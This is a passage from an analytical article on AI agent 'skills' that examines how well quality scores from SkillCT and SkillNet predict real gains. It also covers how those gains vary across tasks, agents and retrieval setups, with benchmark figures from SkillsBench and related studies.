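The estimates were tested on 820 skills that had already been assessed in full. For comparison, the last column of the next table gives the standard deviation of each dimension in the reference set, which is roughly the error from guessing the average score for every skill.

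| Dimension | Correlation with full assessment | Error of the estimate | Error of guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model robustness | 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Efficiency | 0.29 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Stability under rewording | 0.34 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Task granularity | 0.52 | 0.174 | 0.193 |
| Behavior-chain consistency | 0.57 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Capability-boundary handling | 0.67 | 0.039 | 0.051 |

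(Errors are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1.)

For cross-model robustness and efficiency, the estimate is no more accurate than giving every skill the same score. It does better for handling out-of-scope requests, perhaps because skills for similar work lead to similar refusals. Most skills have similar scores, which is the main reason for the small errors that Sun and colleagues emphasize.

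These correlations are with SkillCT's own full assessment, not with success on tasks. Each extra step between estimate and outcome weakens the prediction. If the full score correlated with gain at 0.40, an estimate that correlates with the full score at 0.25 would correlate with gain at only about 0.10, assuming it has no other connection to gain.

### What SkillNet's task results test

Liang and colleagues report that agents with SkillNet earned 40% higher average rewards and took 30% fewer steps on three text simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The models included DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4 Mini. These gains don't necessarily validate SkillNet's five quality dimensions, even though the same project created the skills and the ratings.

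According to Wang and colleagues, the skills were distilled from expert trajectories, or records of successful task attempts, on each of these benchmarks. Such skills can tell the agent which actions tend to work in that simulation. The results usefully show that these skills help an agent with more tasks of the same kind, but the experiment doesn't test whether a skill's scores predict its performance. An agent might have gained as much from the skills if nobody had rated them for safety, completeness or maintainability.

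Testing whether each dimension predicts performance would require comparing skills with different ratings on that dimension. For completeness, researchers could give the same agent skills rated Good and skills rated Poor, all from the same source and for the same tasks, and compare the gains. Some dimensions also need a different outcome measure, since a maintainable skill should be easier to update but may not help an agent finish more household chores.

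SkillGenBench suggests that the source of the skills matters a great deal. In that benchmark, SkillNet's generator worked from repositories and documents instead of expert trajectories, and scores on both kinds of task were slightly lower with its skills than with no skill. That difference is within the margin of error, and the models and tasks differed from those in the three simulations, but the large gains from the simulations did not appear.

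### The same skill with other tasks and agents

A skill's document gets one score, but the gain from using the skill can vary by task. Han and colleagues looked at human-written skills that appear word for word in several SkillsBench tasks. The gain from a spreadsheet skill differed by as much as 66.7 percentage points between tasks, while the gain from a planning skill differed by at most 7.4 points. A finance department that reads about the spreadsheet skill's best result could see almost no benefit on its own spreadsheets.

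Skills written before anyone knows the task may be especially unreliable. Zhou and colleagues had generators write general skills from code repositories without seeing the tasks, which is closer to how a marketplace author works. Agents often did worse with these general skills than with skills written for a known task, and sometimes worse than with no skill.

The benefit carries over better between agents, though not always. Han and colleagues compared 18 agents, each a combination of model and harness, on the 87 SkillsBench tasks. They took pairs of tasks with clearly different gains and checked whether the same task gained more with both of two agents. It did 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance, and the rate ranged from 39% to 96% across pairs of agents. The rate would probably be lower for pairs of tasks with similar gains, which these figures leave out.

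The same skills can also help some agents more than others. With Qwen3.5-397B, the SkillCorpus skills added 13.4 points in Raven and 5.8 in OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues read the trajectories of tasks that only Raven passed. In OpenClaw, the agent tended to write a script and stop without running it, while in Raven it ran the script, checked the result and fixed mistakes. This behavior may explain the gap, but that is an interpretation of selected cases. If it is right, a score for the skill document could not have predicted the difference.

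Cheng and colleagues also saw the same skills help some agents and hurt others. Their method for choosing skills evaluates each skill together with the task, as the relevance rating in SkillCorpus does.

### When the agent has to find the skill

Most paired tests give the agent a suitable skill. In everyday use, the agent or retrieval software has to find one in a large collection, and a skill with a high quality score doesn't help if it isn't chosen.

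A skill whose instructions score higher can still be the worse choice if the agent opens it less often. For example, one expense skill might raise an agent's success rate by 30 points when used, but have a description so vague that the agent opens it for only 60% of suitable requests. Its average gain across all suitable requests would be 18 points. A less thorough skill that adds 22 points, and that the agent opens 90% of the time, would gain almost 20.

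Liang and colleagues built SkillNet-Gym to test how well agents construct, retrieve and combine skills from real collections. They found that agents across a range of models and harnesses still had limited ability to use skills in open collections, particularly to retrieve the right skill and coordinate several at once. Both abilities depend on more than a single skill document, so none of SkillNet's five ratings measures them directly.

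SkillCorpus gives an idea of how much the benefit of skills can depend on retrieval. In a test on 75 SkillsBench tasks, Wang and colleagues added the correct skills to their corpus and checked whether the retrieval software ranked a correct one first. Their trained models did so for 72% of tasks, and the untrained versions for 40%. In a single run of the full system, without the correct skills in the corpus, replacing the trained models with untrained ones lowered the agent's pass rate from 22.6% to 13.8%. The pass rate without skills was 9.2%, so the same collection of skills raised it by 13.4 points with the trained models and by 4.6 with the untrained ones.

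Results for Claude Opus 4.7 allow a rough comparison between retrieved skills and skills that people had matched to the task. Retrieved skills raised its SkillsBench pass rate by 8.0 points in OpenClaw, from 39.1% to 47.1%. In the benchmark's own tests, matched skills added 18.2 points in Claude Code. The harnesses differ and the retrieval test was a single run, but a smaller gain is to be expected when nobody has checked that the skill suits the task.

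After finding a suitable skill, an agent must still apply it correctly. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, agents sometimes failed at this step because they missed a condition in the guidance. A reviewer can check that a skill states its conditions, but whether they hold depends on the request. If the expense skill assumes that every claim is in euros, it may work perfectly until an employee submits a claim in yen.
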